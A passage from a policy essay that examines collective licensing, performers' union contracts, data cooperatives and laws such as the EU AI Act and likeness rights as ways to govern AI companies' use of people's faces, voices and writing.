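But a collective licence covers only works whose rights holders have authorised it. On 2 December 2026 Stim, the Swedish songwriters' society, and IFPI Sweden, which represents record companies, launched a single licence for music in podcasts. It costs at most 4.6 öre ($0.0046) per streamed minute of music. According to The News International's *Sweden launches one-stop music license for podcasts* (2026), it covers five million recordings, but Sony and Warner have not joined. Podcasters still have to ask those two companies for permission to use their recordings.

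Text is harder to track, because nobody logs every photocopy. The UK's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) therefore asks magazine journalists to claim each article by title, month, approximate word count and the publication's serial number (The Freelance, *Time to claim cash for copying of your words*, 2026). In September 2026 ALCS announced that it was paying £12,427,914 to 31,569 members, an average of £394 each. About three-quarters of its 130,000 members got nothing in that round. Helen couldn't claim for her forum posts, because they have no byline or serial number. A society that did accept them would need to know that she posts as oxbow_lake.

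A collecting society cannot license a whole newspaper archive if it can act only for its members. The Nordic countries solved this with extended collective licensing, in which the law applies a representative society's agreement to non-members in the same field unless they opt out. Opting out is not always possible. In Finland, owners cannot forbid photocopying or retransmission, according to the Ministry of Education and Culture's *Extended collective licensing*. By Simmons's conditions, most of the silent non-members have not consented. They are still better off than people who have never heard of an opt-out registry, because an organisation of people like them negotiated the terms and they can claim a share of the money. Bergstrøm, in *The present, past and future role of Extended Collective Licenses*, attributes the system's success partly to public funds, representative societies and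 a culture that supports collective management, and other countries may not have all of these.

### What AI companies can license now

| Licence | Material | Owners who say nothing | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopinor, Norway | Newspaper text | Included, if the state approves Kopinor to represent non-members | National Library, 45 million kroner a year |
| CLA, UK | Books, magazines and journals | Left out | Over 250 publishers opted in |
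| Stim, Sweden | Songs | Left out | Songfox, the first licensee |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Web pages | Left out | Yahoo, the first licensee |

Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) gives the fullest public terms for collective licensing. Kopinor, which represents 23 Norwegian associations of writers, publishers, artists and others, signed it in December 2025 with Norway's National Library. The library will train Norwegian language models on press articles and share the models with the public. Rights holders can withdraw their works only from future training, and models already shared will remain available after the agreement ends. Every three months, rights holders can list articles that the library must delete from its collection, for reasons such as data protection or defamation.

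The agreement deals separately with the people named in the articles. The library itself must comply with the GDPR, and it may not specifically help anyone identify individuals from anonymised data. This division is right because a journalist's society can license her article about Helen but has no authority to consent on Helen's behalf.

The UK scheme covers only copyright owners who choose to join. The Copyright Licensing Agency had promised a licence for the third quarter of 2025, and publishers could sign up from March 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin, they choose which works to offer and for which purposes, such as training a model or letting a chatbot look things up while it answers. Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme* gives the number of sellers, which is little evidence of demand from AI companies. *New AI licensing scheme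 to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the agency had only begun early talks with AI companies when the scheme opened. The organisers' best argument is that large publishers already sell to AI companies directly, and small ones can't.

Stim's licence dates from 2025, and its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. Under Stim's *License for AI services*, a company needs a new licence whenever it retrains its model, which gives songwriters a regular chance to say no. The first version contained only works whose owners Stim had asked individually. In May 2026 the members voted to let the society manage everyone's AI rights by default from 1 June, but Stim (2026) promised that no song would enter a licence until its creator had approved that song. The society therefore monitors and negotiates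 for members who say nothing, without treating their silence as permission, and a scheme for voices could do the same.

Stim divides training fees equally among the licensed works. It wants to divide fees from finished songs based on which works influenced them, and requires licensees to use software that estimates this. Stim calls the method "relatively new and untested" and has a fallback based on the training data. Caution is sensible, since outsiders struggle to tell whether a large model trained on a particular text, and measuring how much each text contributed is harder still.

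Use in AI search is easier to measure because the search engine fetches particular pages for each answer. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes a licence under which Yahoo pays a blanket fee, linked to revenue, to use publishers' pages in its AI search engine Scout. The collective divides the fee among publishers by use. It did not disclose the fee.

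### A right to refuse comes first

Collecting societies can sell permission only to developers who need it, and EU copyright law lets developers mine publicly available works unless the owner has opted out. A national extended licence can therefore cover only works whose owners have validly opted out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Denmark's public broadcaster and other large rights holders had opted out, which gave developers a reason to buy a licence, and that the state approved the country's first extended licence for such mining on 8 December 2025. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), the Finnish lawyer Viveca Still asks whether Nordic societies may also charge for uses that copyright exceptions already allow.

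The same problem would stop most licensing of voices. If the GDPR's legitimate interest rule lets a speech company train on public recordings, the company doesn't need a licence from a society of speakers. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint. A person's legally authorised representative can sign that release, so a society with a proper mandate might be able to sign for its members there.

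Once members have a right, a collecting society can enforce it for those who could never afford a lawsuit. The German music society GEMA won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). In July 2026, a Munich court found that the AI music company Suno had infringed copyright by memorising and reproducing six songs that GEMA represents. The court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue from the songs and pay damages, according to Colliander's *Tysk dom mot AI-musik kan få globala konsekvenser* (2026).

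### Why actors can bargain

Performers' unions have gone furthest in bargaining over bodies and voices. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and other performers, negotiates minimum terms for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer. Its 2025 contract for commercials works like this:

- The producer must give 48 hours' notice before a session to create or use a replica, or less if it hired the performer later than that (DLA Piper (2025)).
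- The performer must consent before anyone makes the replica, and again before anyone trains AI on her data.
- Using the replica to generate a performance costs one and a half times the session fee, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial, according to SAG-AFTRA.
- A producer who uses a synthetic performer, invented by AI and resembling nobody in particular, still pays into the union's pension and health funds, as ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) explains.

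Under the 2026 film and television contract, studios also need a business reason to scan a performer and cannot use replicas to replace strikers. The studios say they don't intend to cast synthetic performers in human roles without "significant additional value" to the film, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. If the union and the studios can't agree on a synthetic performer, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages.

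None of these contracts replaces individual consent. The union sets minimum terms, and each performer decides whether to be copied at all. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Narrativ, which runs an online marketplace for voice replicas in audio advertising, is probably the nearest thing to a licensing body for voices, yet actors still set their own price above the union minimum and approve each advertisement. Actors could have asked for a blanket licence like the songwriters' but seem not to want one for their own voices.

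In Britain, members of the performers' union Equity said they were prepared to refuse scanning on set, and 99% of those voting in an indicative ballot in December 2025 backed industrial action over AI (The Canary). Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* describes the union as still negotiating with producers after the American deal, which Equity's general secretary called a "clear global minimum standard".

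Actors can do this because there are few enough of them to organise, and the studios know their names, already pay them for their faces and voices, and need them to turn up. SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI. People recorded by a doorbell camera have no work to withhold from the company behind it. Helen has this sort of power only at work, where her teaching union could demand terms for recorded video calls and door cameras. Nobody on her street has a contract with the doorbell company that a union could renegotiate.

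### Twenty cents each

Suppose AI companies paid $100 million a year for a licence to train on the faces and voices of 500 million people. Shared equally, that is

$100,000,000 / 500,000,000 = $0.20 each.

If each bank transfer cost 25 cents, the society would spend $125 million distributing $100 million to 500 million people. Paying each of them $20 would take $10 billion a year. The Clearview settlement, paid after the fact, came to little more per person. The ALCS payment is worth having because only 31,569 people shared it.

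The society could instead spend the money jointly, much as producers' fees for synthetic performers go into shared pension and health funds. $100 million would pay for 500 auditors and lawyers at $200,000 a year each, and they could do far more for Helen than 20 cents would. The tiny share is therefore a strong objection to the idea that payment gives each person a reason to agree, but only a weak one to collective payment itself.

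To divide the money by use, the society would have to know whose face is in which file, so it would need a template of every member and would make false matches, just as a face opt-out registry would. Paying every member equally would avoid this, but someone whose voice appears in a thousand recordings would get the same amount as someone who appears in none.

A mandate is even harder to get. Kopinor can claim to represent Norwegian writers because they had already formed associations, and its licence covers non-members only if a state office agrees that Kopinor is representative. People whose faces are recorded have no such association. Even well-organised bodies can have weak mandates. Martin Cid Magazine reports that SAG-AFTRA's members approved the 2026 contract with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, so fewer than 18% of those eligible voted yes. That is acceptable for a contract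 in which each actor can still refuse to be scanned, but it would be a poor basis for licensing the face of someone who never joined.

Whether payment is enough also depends on what people object to. Money can settle a dispute about who gains from a use, but it doesn't remove an objection to being identified. Bourget wanted cafés to play his songs and pay for them. A narrator whose recordings trained a rival voice may have a similar complaint, and a fair fee would go a long way towards meeting it. A woman hiding from a violent former partner objects to being found, and a share of the revenue from the search that finds her wouldn't change that.

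Selling licences for facial identification may also make other people less likely to see it as wrong. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six day-care centres in Haifa fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. The parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy. A company with a licence for half a billion faces might well see searching them as something it had paid for, and a regulator would find it awkward to forbid what an official society had sold. This is a reason to keep identification out of any collective tariff. It applies much less to speech recognition, which few people think is wrong in itself.

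### Bodies that decide as well as sell

Some organisations decide how their members' data is used without selling it, or sell it only on conditions the members set. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation and vote on its rules. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets members store copies of their health records and choose which studies may use them. It doesn't pay them, so that nobody joins a study for the money. Thousands of people used its system to report symptoms for a pollen allergy study. MIDATA has shown that people will share sensitive data through an organisation they control, but its evidence covers only data they could have withheld.

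Data unions bargain or make legal claims for their members. Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, helps drivers request their records and combine them, since one driver's records can't show how a company treats drivers in general. In a case the group supported, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in April 2023 that Uber owed several drivers more information about its automated decisions.

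Data trusts put data under the control of trustees who have a duty to act for the people concerned. The most relevant attempt was an independent trust that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed in 2018 to govern data from street sensors in a planned Toronto district. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser that October because the trust would not force every company to remove identities at the point of collection. Sidewalk Labs cancelled the project in 2020, and the trust never operated. The proposal was weak because a company had designed it to make a data collection plan acceptable, and the people who would walk past the sensors had not chosen it.

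Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station and media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, has decades of recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours. Te Hiku used these recordings to build its own speech recognition software, which was about 86% accurate at first. When an American company offered to pay for recordings of the language, Te Hiku refused. It regards itself as the recordings' guardian, not their owner, and shares them under a licence that requires projects to benefit Māori people.

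This differs from both individual consent and a royalty scheme. The speakers gave their voices to a body they already trusted, for the sake of a language that New Zealand's schools once punished children for speaking. Many Indigenous groups now likewise claim that a community should have authority over data about it. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance set out this claim in 2019. Te Hiku could refuse the buyer because good recordings of Māori were scarce and it held many of them.

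A collective licensing group could not control recordings held by others. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 1,400 hours of web audio labelled as Māori, and the leaders of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, objected publicly that nobody had asked permission. A group that licensed the use of faces would have even less control, since anyone with a phone can photograph a face.

### Who can say no for everyone?

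The best argument for acting together is that one person's refusal often has little effect, because other people's data reveal the same things. A body bargaining for both Helen and Tom would have asked the recruitment platform for more than their data were worth to it, and the platform would have refused the deal. Acting in large numbers also gives people more bargaining power when there are few buyers. The Reuters Institute describes a similar imbalance in news, where many separate publishers face a handful of AI companies.

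Collective licensing can conflict with competition law, because sellers who agree on a price are usually a cartel. American unions have an exemption from competition law, and ASCAP, an American songwriters' society, has worked under a court-supervised agreement since 1941. A body that licensed everyone's voice would need at least as much supervision.

The money also tends to go to whoever already holds the rights. In June 2026 the American musicians' union sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed recordings to the AI music companies Suno and Udio for training and kept the proceeds instead of paying the session musicians (Nyheter24, *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar*, 2026). Some academic publishers have sold contributors' work to AI developers without consulting them, according to Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI*. Similarly, a photo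 platform could collect the fee for Helen's face. Large AI companies may gain too, because they could easily afford a $100 million licence that a university laboratory could not.

Many people who support collective licences still want the right to opt out. In an ALCS survey of British writers, about 81% would welcome a collective licence and 72% preferred to keep the right to opt out (Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*). In 2024, Spain's government drafted an extended collective licence for AI training, then withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work whose owner opted out, but did not explain how this would apply to models already trained on it.

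The objection that a collective decision overrides dissenters is much stronger when the group grants permission than when it refuses, at least for face search. Granting permission exposes the people who voted against it, while refusing only deprives the others of a convenience. The difference is smaller for speech recognition, because after a refusal the software might work badly for speakers with unusual accents. Te Hiku responded to this problem by building the software itself, which took money, skill and a community willing to record its speech.

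A refusal on everyone's behalf also has to bind companies and people who never joined the society. A private body can't do that alone. Even Kopinor's much smaller licence needs the backing of a law and a state office to cover non-members.

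## What would rules that do not depend on consent look like?

A law can bind a company that never joined a scheme and has never heard of Helen, without anyone first having to find out what she wants. Legislators can forbid particular uses of people's data, put duties on whoever collects or holds it, or restrict what a system may produce. Each approach is already at least partly in force somewhere.

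### Forbidding a use

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security cameras. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities gained the power to impose these fines in August 2025, though many countries had not chosen an authority by then. No authority seems to have announced a fine for scraping faces so far.

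The ban leaves out a lot. According to guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, it covers only faces, so it doesn't stop anyone from scraping voices. It also doesn't cover collections used only to train or test a model without identifying the people in them, which probably exempts CommonPool. Because the ban is limited to untargeted scraping, it leaves out tools that gather pictures of one chosen person. It also applies only to creating or expanding a database, so it doesn't affect a company that finished its database before 2025 and adds nothing to it, although the GDPR still applies to that company.

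The ban may not reach Clearview, the obvious target. The GDPR covers a foreign company that monitors people in the EU, wherever its customers are. Whether the AI Act applies depends mostly on where a company sells the system and where people use it or its results. If Helen lived in Lyon and a detective in Ohio searched for her face, Clearview could argue that the sale, the search and the use of the results all happened outside the EU.

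In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues for banning face recognition altogether, calling it the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented. He thinks that even helpful uses get people used to it, and that laws that regulate it without banning it, including the AI Act, speed this up. In a 2018 essay, he and Selinger explained that they single out faces because people can't easily hide or change them, cameras are already everywhere, and governments and websites already hold billions of photos with names attached, so a new system needs little more than software. Singling out faces seems right, because a gait system could use the same cameras, but nobody has a national database that matches gaits to names.

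Some American cities have tried partial bans. Since 2021 Portland, Oregon, has banned businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, but it still lets people unlock their own phones with it. So legislators can easily separate verification from identification. Bans on police use have a worse record. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officers there had been getting live alerts from a private camera network. This supports Hartzog's prediction that exceptions grow, but it also suggests that a strict ban lasts no longer than a narrow rule.

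A complete ban would protect Helen's face from strangers and the police, but not her voice or her posts. For writing, the closest existing rule is a UK law that since 2018 has made it a crime to knowingly re-identify people in data that an organisation has de-identified, without that organisation's permission. There are defences for journalism and the public interest. The offence probably doesn't cover oxbow_lake, because no organisation removed Helen's name from her posts. Parliament could extend it to protect people who post under a false name. But someone can now try to unmask a forum user for a few dollars, and the target would rarely find out.

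### Duties for scrapers and websites

Rules for collectors apply to all of Helen's data, because someone has to copy a photo, a recording or a post before using it. Solove and Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, argue that scraping violates nearly every principle of privacy law, including notice, limits on purpose and the right to deletion. They also think a ban would cripple the internet, since search engines, archives, researchers and journalists all scrape. Courts have heard disputes about scraping for decades, but mostly between companies. Meta, for example, sued a company for scraping its sites after hiring it to scrape other sites. The people in the data have rarely had anyone to represent them.

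Solove and Hartzog want the law to treat the scraping of personal data as a kind of surveillance. A scraper would need a legitimate basis, and the main test would be whether the scraping serves the public interest. The law would encourage scraping that does and restrict scraping for harmful or risky uses. Alberta's requirement of a reasonable purpose, under which Clearview lost, is similar.

Under such a test, a company could not copy the class photo for a face search engine. A speech recognition developer could probably use the boy's video from the bus, since training on it would hardly affect Helen and would help people who rely on captions. The forum is harder to judge because a university might copy it to study why teachers leave the profession, while a company might copy the same pages to sell a tool that unmasks anonymous critics of schools. The test can distinguish these projects only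 if the scraper is honest about its plans and keeps to them.

Data copied for a good purpose is often used for another. Common Crawl archived the web partly so that researchers could study it, and its archives later supplied the images for CommonPool. So the restriction would have to follow the data to each new holder, which requires provenance records that few developers keep. Someone would also have to decide what counts as being in the public interest. Clearview would argue that catching murderers does, and some regulators might agree.

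Solove and Hartzog would also make websites responsible for guarding against scrapers, as part of their existing duty to keep data secure. The teachers' forum could, for example, limit how many pages one visitor can open in an hour. This is the most practical idea for protecting Helen's posts, because only the forum's owner can see the scrapers arrive. But it would also benefit the largest platforms, which could lock out researchers in the name of privacy and go on selling the same posts themselves. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024. Solove and Hartzog warn that the result could be an internet made of "walled gardens".

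A duty of loyalty would deal with the sale. In 2021 Neil Richards and Hartzog proposed that companies should not use data in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trusted them with it, whatever the terms of service allow. Lawyers and doctors already owe similar duties. Helen's video platform could process her voice to carry the call, but it couldn't use the recording to build the lender's stress detector, even though she had clicked "accept".

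In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to an earlier version of the idea that companies should owe loyalty to their users. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and a company that earns its money from advertising gains when its users reveal more. Courts would repeatedly have to decide whose interests come first. A narrow duty that bans a list of clear betrayals would avoid many of these decisions.

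A duty of loyalty also does little for bystanders, because it arises from a relationship with the company. The doorbell company's customer is Helen's neighbour, who might want the doorbell to recognise everyone on the street. A legislature could make the company owe the duty to anyone it records, but then the company would have to serve people with opposing interests. In that case, a rule against searching doorbell videos by face would be simpler.

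### Rights against imitation

A likeness right lets a person control the use or imitation of her face, voice or identity. Most of these rights began as protection for celebrities in advertisements. In the 1980s Ford wanted Bette Midler for a commercial. When she declined, Ford hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her voice. A federal appeals court let Midler sue, and a jury awarded her $400,000.

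Legislators have been extending these rights to AI:

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. It also lets people sue whoever distributes a tool mainly designed to imitate someone without permission.
- The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, and it lapses in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it. A licence to copy a living person could last at most ten years and would need a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
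- Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to let people object when anyone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without consent. The right would last until fifty years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The bill gave 31 March 2026 as its starting date.

Courts elsewhere have moved in the same direction without new laws. A Japanese voice actor asked a Tokyo court to make TikTok remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. He lost in September 2026 because the videos were already gone, but the court held that exploiting the commercial appeal of someone's voice can infringe publicity rights (*Your voice is not a genre*, The Tokyo Ticker, 2026).

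These laws also restrict human imitators. Johnny Cash's estate has sued Coca-Cola under the ELVIS Act over an advertisement sung, according to GW Law, by Shawn Barker, who performs in a Johnny Cash tribute act. If Barker simply sounds like Cash, a broad reading of the law would limit what he may do with his own voice.

The same difficulty arises in a case about Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts with AI hosts. David Greene, a former National Public Radio presenter, sued in January 2026, alleging in *Greene v. Google* (2026) that Google had used his voice without permission to develop the product. Google tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, which is a matter for copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order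 Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He held that the claims concerned the program's output, not its input, and that copyright covers recordings of a voice but not the voice itself. Google pointed out that Midler's imitator was human, but Breyer thought this made no difference.

Breyer sent the case back to state court, where in October a judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint had no legal basis (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). He also noted that federal copyright law would override any claim about the copying itself. On that reasoning, American states can restrict the imitation of a voice more easily than the training behind it.

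Greene still has to show that the voice is his. Google says it belongs to a paid professional actor. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that his forensic analysis gave only 53% to 60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings. Similarity proves little without other evidence, because many men sound alike. The United States has about 130 million adult men, so at a false match rate of 1%, any synthetic male voice would match about 1.3 million of them. If the actor exists and nobody asked him to sound like Greene, Greene should probably lose, even if many listeners were fooled.

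### What a musician's name retrieves

Jason Isbell, a country and rock songwriter, and three other musicians sued the AI music company Suno in August 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Isbell, Lowery and colleagues, 2026) alleges that a user who types only a musician's name gets a song, a description and a picture that evoke that musician. They call the name a "retrieval key". None of the suit's 17 counts is about copyright, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. The musicians say they don't claim to own any genre and don't want to stop anyone, human or machine, from making blues.

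Suno replied that naming a musician is a way of describing a sound. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports Suno's claim that it replaces names with descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians answer that users can get a name past the filter by putting spaces between its letters. Suno also argues that Congress chose to leave artistic style unprotected, and that states can't reverse this by calling style a likeness.

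The evidence so far is mixed. For "jason isbell", Suno produced what it described as contemporary Americana with fingerpicked acoustic guitar, which would fit hundreds of singers. But a prompt for the salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced lyrics containing his name, with its accent (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*), which genre labels would not do.

Sixteen more plaintiffs, including The Chicks, joined on 24 November, and the next day the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case. The denial was procedural because the musicians had just replaced the complaint that Suno wanted dismissed, and Suno can try again. In the new complaint, the musicians also challenge Suno's latest model, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. They argue that a record company can license a recording but not the singer's identity. The Flickr licences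 have the same gap, because the photographer gave permission but the person in the picture did not.

### Consent at the point of imitation

Likeness rights still rely on consent, but they require it at a point where it can work. A company that wants to clone Helen's voice has chosen her, so it knows, or should know, whom to ask. It can tell her what the clone will say, for how long and to whom, which is roughly what the NO FAKES bill would require and what performers' unions already negotiate. She can refuse without hiding or staying silent on the bus, and she can withdraw her consent later without anyone having to retrain a model. None of this is true when someone scrapes her voice along with a million others.

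The right has to cover more than commercial exploitation, though, because few advertisers would want to use an ordinary person's likeness. In January 2024, a recording spread around Baltimore County, Maryland, in which a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school's athletic director had faked it with AI. The principal received threats and stopped working at the school for a time. The athletic director was eventually sentenced to four months in jail for disrupting school operations. A law written to stop advertisers from imitating singers would not have helped the principal much, but Denmark's proposal would cover a case like this.

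### Nobody owns a style

Copyright protects a particular sequence of words, and Helen owns the copyright in her forum posts. It doesn't protect ideas or methods, including her punctuation habits or her "Mind you". If it did, whoever first published a habit could stop everyone else from writing that way, which would hinder new writers, who mostly learn by imitation. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised replicas of faces and voices, but declined to recommend one for artistic style.

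Most people lose little if writing style is left unprotected, since hardly any reader would recognise Helen from her sentences alone. A written imitation usually has to use her name to harm her, and likeness laws often cover names. From August 2025, for example, the writing software Grammarly had an "expert review" tool that gave paying users AI-generated comments credited to real writers and academics, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. None of them appear to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

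The investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, and Grammarly withdrew its AI expert review tool. Angwin learned that the tool used her name only from another journalist's reporting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). So people can be unaware of a use even when it names them. According to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026), the company's defence was that the experts' works are "publicly available".

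That would be a reasonable defence for learning from Angwin's articles, but not for signing her name to advice she never gave. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) reports that she said the edits made sentences "worse, more complex". But she would have had little to object to if the tool had offered the same comments without anyone's name on them.

Here is what each rule would do for Helen, if it applied where she lives:

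| Rule | Class photo | Phone call on the bus | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on scraping faces | Keeps it out of new face search databases | Nothing | Nothing |
| Complete ban on face recognition | Stops all searches for her face, including by police | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public-interest test for scraping | Stops a face search company, may allow training | Probably allows training for speech recognition | Depends on the scraper's purpose |
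| Duty of loyalty | Binds the social media site, if it extends to people in users' photos | Binds the site where the boy posts his video, on the same condition | Binds the forum's owner |
| Likeness right | Stops fake pictures of her, not searches | Stops a clone of her voice | Stops false use of her name, not imitation of her style |

No rule in the table clearly stops one curious person from asking an AI agent who oxbow_lake is. The agent reads a few dozen public pages, too few to count as mass scraping, and does not imitate anyone. Only something like an extended version of the British offence would apply.

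### What the rules would cost

A complete ban on face recognition can fairly be called paternalistic, because it would stop adults from using the technology on themselves. The other rules are much less paternalistic. The EU's ban doesn't prevent anyone from giving pictures to a dataset like FHIBE, and a likeness right lets people decide whether others may imitate them.

The loss of useful tools is a bigger worry. When Facebook shut down its face recognition in 2021, blind users lost automatic descriptions that named the friends in a photo. A phone could do this with a short list of friends who had agreed, provided it immediately discarded everyone else's face template. Speech recognition and captions need recordings of many voices but don't need to identify the speakers, so a rule against identification wouldn't affect them. People with motor neurone disease can still clone their own voices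 under a likeness right, because they consent to it themselves.

Some uses of data can't be allowed only for limited purposes. In 2023 a journalist working on a German podcast used PimEyes to find pictures of Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for about thirty years. The search took him about half an hour. Police arrested her in Berlin a few months later, though they credited a different lead. The search worked because PimEyes had copied the faces of millions of people who were not suspected of anything, and a woman hiding from a violent former partner would be just as easy to find. An exception for journalists would still require someone to keep the database. I think the ban is justified here, even though it would also prevent useful searches like this one.

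The hardest objection to likeness rights is that they can restrict free expression. Satirists imitate politicians, and film-makers portray living people against their wishes. Exceptions for parody and news help, but a website that receives a complaint has good reason to delete the material without checking whether an exception applies, because it loses nothing by wrongly deleting a joke. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating free speech. The safest laws are probably those that target imitations people could mistake for the real person and exempt anything that is clearly labelled or clearly a joke.

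### Foreign firms and the state

A ban on scraping has to be enforced against the company that scrapes, which may be abroad with no local assets, like Clearview. A rule about imitation can be enforced against the website that hosts the result. The Tokyo actor didn't need to find whoever had made the clone, because he could sue TikTok's operator. Regulators can also fine a scraper's local customers, as in Sweden, but neither method removes a face from a foreign database.

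Governments tend to exempt themselves. The AI Act doesn't apply to national security. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find kidnapped people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or trace suspects of serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in urgent cases police can start first if they request approval within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser.

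These exceptions are defensible in principle, but much depends on whether anyone can check how they are used. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, where city rules banned face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's law already covered results obtained from someone else's software, so clearer wording would not have helped. The city needed someone outside the police who could see the requests.
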